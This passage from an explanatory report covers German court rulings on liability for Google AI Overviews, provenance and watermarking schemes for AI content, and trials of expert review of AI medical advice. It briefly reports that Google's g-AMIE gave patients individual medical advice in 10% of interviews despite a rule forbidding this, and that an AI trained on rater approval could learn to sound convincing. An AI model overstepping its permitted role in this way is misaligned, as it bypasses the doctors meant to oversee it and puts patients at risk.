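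LG München I (2026) held that the overview was Google's own statement. German search engines normally answer for other people's pages only after someone reports an obvious violation, partly because they can't investigate every page and the internet would be unusable without them. The court gave several reasons for treating overviews differently:

- The overview organised and evaluated the material in its own words, and made claims found on none of the linked pages.
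- Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could compare the output with the linked pages without contacting their authors.
- People can use the internet without AI Overviews, because ordinary links already make it searchable.
- The publisher could not sue the linked sites, which had not made the claims. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publisher might have no remedy against anyone.

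Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that readers' ability to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it. German law already applies this rule to newspaper headlines, which many people read without the article. The overview made sense on its own and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

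The court also weighed Google's freedom of expression. It classed some of the claims, such as the one about dubious practices, as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact. But it gave Google's interest less weight because these opinions came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's convictions. The overview was therefore legally Google's statement even though nobody at Google believed it, which would puzzle many philosophers of testimony.

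The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on February 2, 2026, to seek a correction. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed the lawyers to an online form. Eight days later a new search still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court issued an injunction anyway, because Google composes a new text for each search and the false claims could return.

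The injunction is temporary and includes no damages. The publisher also lost on two points. One concerned a claim that it worked with a debt collector, which the publisher had not shown to be false. In June, Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google planned to appeal.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of the same product. A perfume company objected that Google's AI features listed cheap imitations when people searched for its brands. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the claim, reasoning that an ordinary user sees an AI Overview as a new format for search results, and that Google neither presents the text as its own nor determines what is in it.

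SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the rulings are compatible. The Berlin case was about trademarks, so the court had to ask whether Google was using the brand names to promote its own business. The texts there also mostly stayed close to the search results, while the Munich overview added claims that were not in them. On this reading, Google is most clearly responsible for what auditors would call unsupported claims. But the courts also disagreed about how much control Google has over its summaries, so the rulings are only partly compatible. The Munich court's view is more convincing on that point, because Google designs the system that produces the summaries, even if it doesn't choose each sentence.

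### Should the law treat the provider as the speaker?

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno defends the Munich approach, arguing mainly that a company need not understand every output to be liable for the system it controls. Liability would also give the company a reason to find errors before they do damage, which neither the reader nor the person described can do. Vetrugno sees German courts converging on this approach, citing a Frankfurt ruling that accepted such liability in principle, a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication, and the Hamm case.

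The patent and trademark firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that search engines have always ranked and organised other people's material automatically, and that putting the result into sentences should not by itself make them authors. Liability for every sentence could lead providers to block too much, including accurate warnings about a real fraud. Grünecker also cites an EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat providers as authors of everything their models produce. The code is weak support because it is not binding and is mainly about transparency.

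A duty to check an AI answer only after a complaint would be a compromise. The Munich court considered this possibility but refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Google would have to compare the disputed text with its sources. Grünecker thinks this may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship.

The compromise works reasonably well for a publisher that searches for its own name and has lawyers who can complain. It would do less for a parent who gets wrong advice about a baby's allergy, because the parent may not discover the mistake and may be the only person who ever sees the answer.

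### Errors that nobody sues over

These rulings are evidence of how judges assign responsibility, but not of how often AI answers are wrong or which system is safest. The publisher in Munich and Moffatt, the passenger in Vancouver, could each point to a specific false statement. Most people who believe a false AI answer can't do that, or lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Even Moffatt, who won, received only C$812.02 including interest and fees. Companies may also settle the strongest claims privately.

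None of these cases was brought by someone who had followed false medical advice, although auditors have found false and dangerous medical claims in AI Overviews. Such a person would have to prove that the answer caused the injury, and the law might offer little protection against bad information from any publisher. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The correct time was two to five minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A new EU directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, extends product liability to software but still does not count information as a product. It is unclear whether an AI answer would count as software or as information.

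A patient misled by a doctor can also complain to the medical regulator, which can act on a pattern of complaints and suspend a licence even if no patient sues. The closest equivalent in these cases is the German consumer association, which stopped the clinic's false claims without having to find a harmed patient.

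## Tests of citation and provenance designs

Before readers can complain about a false claim, or check a doubtful one, they have to find out where it came from. Companies and researchers have designed several kinds of record to help, and they use the word "provenance" for most of them. The records answer four different questions:

- Where did this file come from? A camera maker, publisher or AI company can attach signed data to a file or hide a mark in its content. This could help to restore an answerable speaker, if the signer is willing to answer for the content.
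- Which passage supports this claim? A quotation beside each claim gives readers a traceable source, and may keep the source's qualifications in view.
- Which training documents shaped this answer? A good record of these would give a traceable source even to answers that a model composes from memory. It might also reveal that several agreeing answers go back to one page.
- Who checked the source? Website ratings, published referees' reports and retraction notices could restore visible credentials, evidence of checking before publication, and correction.

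### Signed files

The leading standard for signed files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft co-founded it. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, describe how it works. In outline:

1. A camera, editing program or AI system writes a manifest, which records what made the file and how anyone has edited it.
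2. The software computes a short code from the file's contents and adds it to the manifest. If someone changes the file, the code no longer matches.
3. The software signs the manifest with a secret key, and a certificate shows whose key it is.
4. The reader's software, called a validator, recomputes the code and checks the signature and certificate.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard, describes ways around several of these steps. Adam Horshack had shown that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later an Adobe validator still reported the signature as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. The researchers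 also changed the location recorded in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro and the date on another image, and the validators displayed the false details.

An image from an Arizona government pilot passed signature validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They consider the cryptography sound and think better rules could fix the problems, but they advise against relying on the standard for journalism or legal evidence yet.

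Websites often remove the signed data, so most readers won't have a signature to check for forgery. The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried the credentials, and posted it on eight social platforms. None of the platforms kept the credentials, and only YouTube showed any sign that the video was artificial.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that, to deter people from removing provenance data, validators would have to treat its absence as suspicious. Genuine photos would then need signatures too, so a small newspaper whose old cameras can't sign photos could be suspected of forgery.

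### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive when a website removes the signed data. In images, software makes tiny changes that people can't see. In text, it influences the choice of words. One well-known method, called KGW after the initials of its inventors, works as follows:

1. Before the model picks each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
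2. The software makes the green tokens slightly more probable.
3. A detector with the same key counts the green tokens in a text. If the lists are of equal size, about half the tokens in ordinary writing will be green.

For a text with n tokens, g of them green, the detector calculates

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

A high z means the text has more green tokens than chance would easily produce. Suppose the watermark makes 65% of tokens green. In 200 tokens, that means 130 green ones and a z of 4.2, which unmarked text would reach less than once in 10,000 tries. In 20 tokens, it means 13 green ones and a z of only 1.3. Unmarked text would score that high about one time in eight, so a detector that rarely flags human writing by mistake has to miss most short watermarked passages.

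PaperCheck (2026) describes an evaluation in which detectors missed 70% of short passages watermarked with KGW and 80% of those watermarked with a research version of Google's SynthID. Paraphrasing removed the watermark from at least 98% of the texts the detectors had caught. PaperCheck is a company blog describing someone else's tests, but Young and colleagues also report that paraphrasing defeats text watermarks and that watermarks are harder to detect in short passages.

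Image watermarks seem sturdier. In a small test by NewsGuard, Gemini recognised all five images from Google's generator after the visible watermarks were removed.

Even successful detection may not show who did the thinking. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release written by a person could carry Claude's watermark if the person used Claude to tidy or translate it. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make genuine material look artificial or artificial material look genuine. Someone could make a trivial AI edit to a real photo so that websites label it as AI-generated.

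A parent using a chatbot already knows that the answer comes from AI. The watermark would be more useful if someone copied the answer onto a web page, because another AI system could then avoid using that page as a source. But a light rewrite might hide the answer's origin.

Ordinary readers may not be able to check text. According to Vappingo, OpenAI initially limited its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. OpenAI offers the public an image checker, but OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* explains that the result is inconclusive when the checker finds no mark, since someone may have removed it.

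### Labels and the law

Social platforms can read these marks and turn them into visible labels. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169 of 516 posts. Indicator ran a second audit in March 2026, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, and found better results on every platform except Instagram. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the material, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

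Some failures came from companies using different kinds of data. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI tool that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had marked them in a field that the other platforms apparently don't read.

Governments have begun to make marking compulsory. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark artificial text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect them, according to United Nations University. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market have until the end of the year, according to AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking the output of new models wherever people use them,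 with watermarks in text and C2PA data in supported files.

People can't see this kind of mark. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* notes that Claude's text has no visible label and that users can't turn the watermark off. The EU law separately requires anyone who publishes AI text to inform the public about matters of public interest, which may include public health, to disclose that AI produced it. This duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, so the law accepts a person who answers for the text in place of a label.

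*The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that China has had rules on AI labels for platforms since September 2025. By March 2026, California, India, South Korea and Vietnam had also approved rules on AI labels or were about to bring them into force. Some laws also require AI companies to offer detection tools, but in August 2026 Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found that seven providers seemed to have none. Among the providers with detectors, only one had a detector that recognised all of the company's own images.

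These duties concern how content was made. A company can comply with them in full by marking its chatbot's answers correctly, even if one of those answers gives a parent dangerous advice.

### Quotations tied to claims

Links in AI answers often lead to pages that don't support the claims beside them. One remedy is to show the exact words meant to support each claim. Anthropic has offered developers a feature that does this, called Citations, since January 2025.

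1. The developer supplies documents, and software splits them into sentences.
2. As the model composes its answer, it indicates which sentences support each claim.
3. The software copies those sentences from the document and attaches them to the answer.

Because software copies the quotation, the model can't invent it. The model can still choose an irrelevant sentence or claim more than the sentence supports. Anthropic reported that the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most developers' own methods, and one customer, Endex, reported that invented sources and formatting problems fell from 10% to zero. These figures come from the seller and a satisfied customer, and they don't measure how often the quoted words fully support the claim.

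Better evidence on that point comes from GopherCite, an older model that DeepMind trained to support its answers with quotations. In 2022 DeepMind asked people to judge its answers. They rated 80% of answers to one set of factual questions as both plausible and supported, and 67% of answers to questions that needed longer explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%. Current models may well do better.

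An exact quotation can still support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

Quotations make some other errors easier to catch. The parent whose child had bumped their head could have seen, without searching a whole page, that the quoted words did not mention keeping the child awake. However, a short quotation can omit a qualification. A sentence advising peanut at four to six months is misleading if the next sentence, about an allergy test, is missing.

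In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue that citations alone don't give users enough access to the basis of an answer. Users should also be able to see why the system chose a source, and to challenge the answer if the source doesn't support it. Quoting the source helps users find the mismatch, but the developer still has to provide a way to report it and someone to act on the report.

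### Finding the training documents

An answer from memory has no fetched page to quote. For such answers, the Allen Institute for AI offers OLMoTrace, which searches the published training data of its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. The software finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, up to about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
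3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and combines excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer, giving rare words more weight.

For one model, the search covers 3.2 billion documents. The main steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage, so speed is no longer a serious obstacle. A language model rated the documents' relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 1.82 for the first document shown and 1.50 for the top five.

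The system needs a model's full training data, and the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude don't publish theirs. They could run a similar search themselves, but outsiders couldn't confirm that it was complete.

A more basic problem is that a matching passage may have contributed little to the answer. The model might have learned about peanut feeding from hundreds of pages that used other words. Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence for it.

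The search can also miss the true source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with changed variable names. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how high it ranked the true source. Each changed name broke up a match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared. An ordinary paraphrase would probably cause the same problem.

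Other researchers try to estimate causes directly. They define a document's influence by asking how the model would have behaved if its developers had trained it without that document. If L(q) measures how improbable the model finds an answer q, the influence of document z is

L(q) without z − L(q) with z

A positive result means that the document made the answer more likely. Retraining a large model once for every document is impossible, so researchers use an approximation called an influence function:

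(1/N) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

N is the number of training documents. The two ∇ terms describe how small changes in the parameters would affect the model's fit to the answer and to the document. H corrects for how strongly such changes affect the model's fit to the training data as a whole. A document gets a high score if training on it would also have pushed the model towards the answer.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that simple word matching beats influence estimates of this type on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. *DATE-LM* (2025) suggests that word matching did well in earlier tests partly because the training text often shared words with the question and answer. When the experimenters consistently corrupted the facts in the training texts to break this overlap, the influence estimates did better.

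The most convincing check of an attribution method is to remove the documents it identifies as influential and retrain the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) did this, and the retrained model assigned lower probability to the sentences the original had generated, as expected if the removed documents had influenced them. But the test used only five prompts, and retraining results also vary by chance. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites earlier findings that influence estimates mostly reflect surface features of a text and are less reliable for factual content, which is what a parent asking about peanuts would care about. For now, these methods are more useful to researchers than to readers.

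### Who checked the source

A reader who has found the source may not know whether to trust it. Since May 2026, a browser extension from NewsGuard has shown the company's ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. NewsGuard's journalists rate websites against nine criteria, and the extension puts a score out of 100 beside each rated site the chatbot cites. NewsGuard (2026) reports that when ChatGPT cited the Russian state news agency TASS about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension showed a score of 15 and advised "maximum caution".

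The extension costs $4.95 a month and covers more than 13,000 sites. NewsGuard is selling a remedy for a problem its own audits publicise, though that doesn't make the audits wrong. Its announcement gives examples but no test of whether readers who use the extension end up with fewer false beliefs. A site's rating also can't show whether the chatbot reported the site correctly, so it would not have exposed Meta AI's mistake about *Le Point*.

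NewsGuard's audit before the US midterm elections shows why such ratings might be useful. According to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), NewsGuard analysts asked seven chatbots about topics covered by 12 partisan websites that pose as independent local news. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, and the rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan. The rate would probably be much lower for typical election questions, since the analysts chose topics these sites had covered. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) adds that the audit did not measure whether anyone believed the answers.

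Raters also need time to find a new site and learn who runs it. The Alaska Independent registered its website on May 30, and a local newspaper reported on the organisation behind it on August 7. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that NPR could not identify the operators of another site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. ChatGPT cited the site when NPR asked about a close race in Michigan. Google's products avoided promoting these sites, according to Huo, so a company can filter out some of them without showing readers a score.

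NewsGuard has gone further with its own chatbot, which draws only on about 12,000 of the more than 36,000 sources it has rated. It charges $6 a month and promises half the revenue to the publishers the chatbot cites (NewsGuard, 2026). Such a system should exclude the Kalamazoo Beacon by default, but it will also exclude good sources that nobody has rated, much as the Royal Society once excluded authors who did not know a Fellow.

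For research papers, some records of checking already exist. Since June 2025, *Nature* has published referees' reports with the newly submitted papers it accepts, so readers can see what the referees questioned. Crossref, which registers identifiers for journal articles, has offered a large database of retractions for free since 2023. An AI system could look up every paper in that database before citing it, which would be far more reliable than depending on the model's memory. But this would catch only retracted papers, so it would not have prevented misuse of the 1980 letter about opioids, which needed a warning about its limits.

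### One answer with all four records

Suppose a chatbot tells the parent of a baby with severe eczema to introduce peanut at four to six months, after asking the doctor about an allergy test. Suppose also that the answer comes with every record described here and that all the records work.

| Record | What the parent could learn | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signed data and watermark | An AI model composed the answer, and the guideline file is unchanged since the US institute signed it | Whether the advice is right |
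| Quoted passage | The expert panel's own words about age and testing | Any exception on another page, and any later change in the advice |
| Training documents | Pages that use similar wording, perhaps including old parents' forums | Which pages, if any, led the model to this answer |
| Checks on the source | A named panel graded the evidence, and the journal has not retracted the LEAP trial | Whether anyone checked this answer, or whether it suits this baby |

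The quotation and the record of checks would be most useful to this parent, who could take both to the doctor. The training documents would add little once the parent had the guideline.

All four records could also have looked reassuring in 2001, when the official advice was to keep peanut away from such babies. The American Academy of Pediatrics could have signed the file, a chatbot could have quoted it accurately, many training documents would have matched it, and the Academy had excellent credentials. The parent could have discovered the advice's weakness only by asking what evidence the Academy had and learning that it was expert opinion.

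### Credentials for AI systems

In March 2026, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research proposed a more ambitious set of records for a future in which AI systems get much of their information from each other. They note that current tools such as SynthID mainly indicate whether AI generated something, which is a poor guide to whether it misleads. A real photo can mislead in the wrong context, and someone may use AI just to remove a background, without misleading anyone.

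The proposals would give each AI system a secure credential identifying its owner, its model version and its main training data. When one system asked another for information, both would keep a permanent log of the question, the reply and the sources behind it. If two systems disagreed, a third could examine the logs and decide between them. An AI system should also be able to state what would invalidate its conclusion, so that people could try to prove it wrong.

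Other proposals depend on people. Libraries, universities and cultural organisations would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of material that humans have checked. Developers would publicly log major changes to their models and retract false outputs. Retracting outputs comes closest to a journal's correction notice, though developers would still have to reach the people who read the false answer.

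Marchal and colleagues propose these designs without testing them, and acknowledge some of the difficulties. Governments or companies could use detailed records of authorship for surveillance. Long explanations can make people trust a system too much, as citations do in some experiments. Since language models often make the same mistakes, an AI adjudicator might share the error it was supposed to correct.

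A deeper objection is that a record of origin doesn't commit anyone to the truth of a claim. Young and colleagues accept this about signed data and say that trust has to depend on the signer. The Royal Society put its name on the *Philosophical Transactions* for two centuries while declining responsibility for the facts in it. An AI company that marks a text as its model's work likewise identifies the source without inviting anyone to believe the text.

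The objection holds for marks that show only that AI was involved. It is weaker when a publisher signs its own work, because readers then know whom to hold responsible. If *Le Point* had signed all its videos, and readers or chatbots had checked for the signature, the forged one would have been easier to spot. A hospital could go further and sign both an AI-written page about infant feeding and a statement that its pediatricians had checked the page and would correct any errors. The signature would show that the statement came from the hospital, but the pediatricians would still have to check the page.

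## Trials of expert review and the case of machine-checked proof

A hospital that puts its name to AI-written advice has to decide what its doctors will check. They can do one or more of four things:

- Write the test criteria. Experts decide what a good answer contains, and developers use their criteria to test the system before release. OpenAI's physicians did this for health questions. The experts see none of the answers that patients later get.
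- Check a sample. Experts learn roughly how often the system is wrong, but most of the wrong answers still reach readers.
- Handle flagged cases. Software picks out whatever looks risky and a person deals with it. Errors that the software doesn't flag get through.
- Approve each answer. Nothing reaches the reader until a person has agreed to it.

In the checking formula, e(1 − kd), k is 1 if someone approves each answer and 0.01 if they check one in 100. Good test criteria leave k at zero but can lower e, the share of answers that are wrong before any checking.

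### AI advice for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, has used three of these arrangements. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but no medical degree. As the officer types up a visit, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to a language model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but may ignore the advice. The patient never sees the model's text, and the officer remains responsible for the treatment.

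Penda's clinical staff wrote the examples that define a red alert. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history set off so many alerts that staff loosened the rule, because clinicians stop reading alerts that come too often. The staff had also audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no harmful advice in the 99 they could score. That sample is too small to rule out a harm rate as high as 3%, which would still produce no harmful outputs in 99 cases about one time in 20 (0.97⁹⁹).

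NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case where the tool helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with a recommendation to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

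*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such help is typical by comparing 39,849 visits. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. A bigger weakness is that the physicians saw only the written records, and the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

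A later trial at the same clinics measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation funded this trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, although some Penda staff were again among the authors. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

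Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. The records improved again, with about 70% higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan.

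The clinicians' responses to red alerts may help explain why better advice did not clearly improve recoveries. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 alerts and judged the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these responses unjustified. At least 634 of those must have been responses to good advice, so the usual mistake was probably not using all of it. Korom and colleagues had similarly found that, in the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts resolved only slightly more of the problems than clinicians who couldn't. Those who saw the alerts improved after Penda coached them and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues, but the later trial added no such incentives.

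### A doctor's signature on every consultation

Google has tested the strictest arrangement, in which a doctor approves everything. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called g-AMIE that interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. It writes up the case and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor then reads and edits both, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

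Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went to the AI, a primary care doctor with a few years' experience, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all working under the same restrictions. The AI's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues accept that the study probably underestimates the human clinicians, who were unfamiliar with the format.

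The supervising doctors' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The same doctors' edits improved the human clinicians' diagnoses in 10 to 12 cases per group. Some edits to the AI's notes only made them shorter, for example by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis. In 10% of the interviews, the AI gave the patient individual medical advice before any doctor had seen the case.

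A doctor's signature has value even when it doesn't improve the diagnosis, because it gives the patient a named doctor who accepted the advice and can explain it. But the explanation will be thin if the doctor approved the note without examining it closely.

### Errors that reviewers accept and errors they add

The supervisors' results fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse on decisions than on creative tasks such as writing. Most of the experiments used older systems and brief tasks,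 so the average can't be used to predict how a trained reviewer would do with a current model.

The pattern makes sense once the checking formula allows for mistakes by the checker. Suppose a reviewer looks at every answer, corrects a share d of the wrong ones and spoils a share f of the right ones. The share of answers that are wrong afterwards is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the share of answers that are wrong, d is the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and f is the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. If 10% of answers are wrong, a reviewer who catches 30% of errors, like the *BMJ*'s referees, does more good than harm only by spoiling fewer than 3.3% of the right ones. If only 2% are wrong, the limit falls to 0.6%. A more accurate system therefore needs a more careful reviewer, or one who intervenes only when sure.

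Reviewers can also trust AI too much, accepting output they would have rejected or corrected on their own. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

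Over-reliance could get worse as AI improves, because its errors become rarer and people are bad at spotting things they rarely see. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A doctor who has approved 200 good answers in a row is in a similar position. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of bags to keep staff alert and to measure what they miss. A hospital could plant wrong answers in a reviewer's queue for the same reasons, and would then know its own value of d.

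Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would reduce over-reliance, but it would probably also make them neglect more good advice, as the Kenyan clinicians did. They need some way to tell a good answer from a bad one, such as a quoted guideline or a test result, and enough time to use it.

### How many reviewers it would take

The number of reviewers needed is

answers × minutes per check ÷ minutes each reviewer works

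Penda's system produced more than 8,000 outputs a day in 2025, from about 1,000 visits. Towards the end of the first study, about 35% of visits by clinicians with the tool set off a red alert. If a check takes two minutes and a reviewer works six hours a day, the options compare as follows:

| What the reviewers check | Checks per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every output | 8,000 | 44 |
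| One alert for each visit that sets one off | 350 | 2 |
| A random sample | 100 | About half of one person's day |

Penda has just over 100 clinical officers, so checking everything would require almost half as many additional people. The tool avoids the need for extra staff by sending its alerts to the officer already with the patient. The median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool.

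Reviewing a public chatbot's answers would take far more time. If each of the 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT every week asked only one, two-minute checks would take 10 million hours a week. That would occupy about 333,000 doctors full-time, each reviewing answers for 30 hours a week. Agweyu and colleagues give an average of 3.9 doctors per 1,000 people for richer countries, so this would require every doctor in a country of 85 million. In sub-Saharan Africa, with 0.3 per 1,000, it would require every doctor for 1.1 billion people.

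Two minutes may also be too short. Supervising g-AMIE took a doctor about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a doctor could supervise about 1.7 consultations in the time it takes to hold one. That would help a crowded clinic, but the added capacity is tiny compared with the number of questions people already ask chatbots.

Expert review becomes practical when many people read the same text. If a hospital's pediatricians spent half an hour on each of 1,000 common questions about babies, the work would take 500 hours. If 10,000 parents then read each answer, that would be less than a fifth of a second of a doctor's time per reading. But the system would have to show the approved words unchanged, whereas Google's AI Overviews almost never repeat their wording from one day to the next. It would also have to recognise when the standard answer doesn't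 fit a particular baby.

### AI-written notes that people must approve

The social network X already runs a system in which many people read each approved text. Its Community Notes are short corrections that appear under misleading posts. Volunteers propose and rate the notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful, which takes at least ten or so ratings. The volunteers need no expertise, so the system relies on their independent agreement.

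Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes too. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports on four weeks in June 2026. One AI writer, built by the team that runs Community Notes, proposed 41% of all notes and produced 52% of those displayed, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. It needs fewer ratings because it predicts which posts will attract enough attention, discards its weaker drafts and withdraws notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no proposal from a person and 30% had none from an AI.

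These figures come from the system's own developers, but outside researchers also found that volunteers liked AI notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters on the left, on the right and in the centre rated the AI notes more favourably on average than the human ones, even though X labels AI notes as such. But only 13% of the AI notes were displayed, compared with 18% of the human notes. This was partly because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so about two-thirds of the human notes on shared posts came first and collected more ratings.

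A favourable rating doesn't prove that a note is true. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes. The developers trained one of the AI writer's models on what volunteers had found helpful. That could teach it to sound convincing as well as to be right, and volunteers who don't open the sources might not notice the difference.

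X has also tried having people improve AI drafts instead of only voting on them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of these "collaborative notes" up to early May, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim, but the comparison between kinds of suggestion rests on only 285 revisions. Collaborative notes reached display less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few volunteers took part. Miller and colleagues likewise found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. AI can write as many notes as X will accept, but there must still be enough people to review and approve them.

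### What a proof checker verifies

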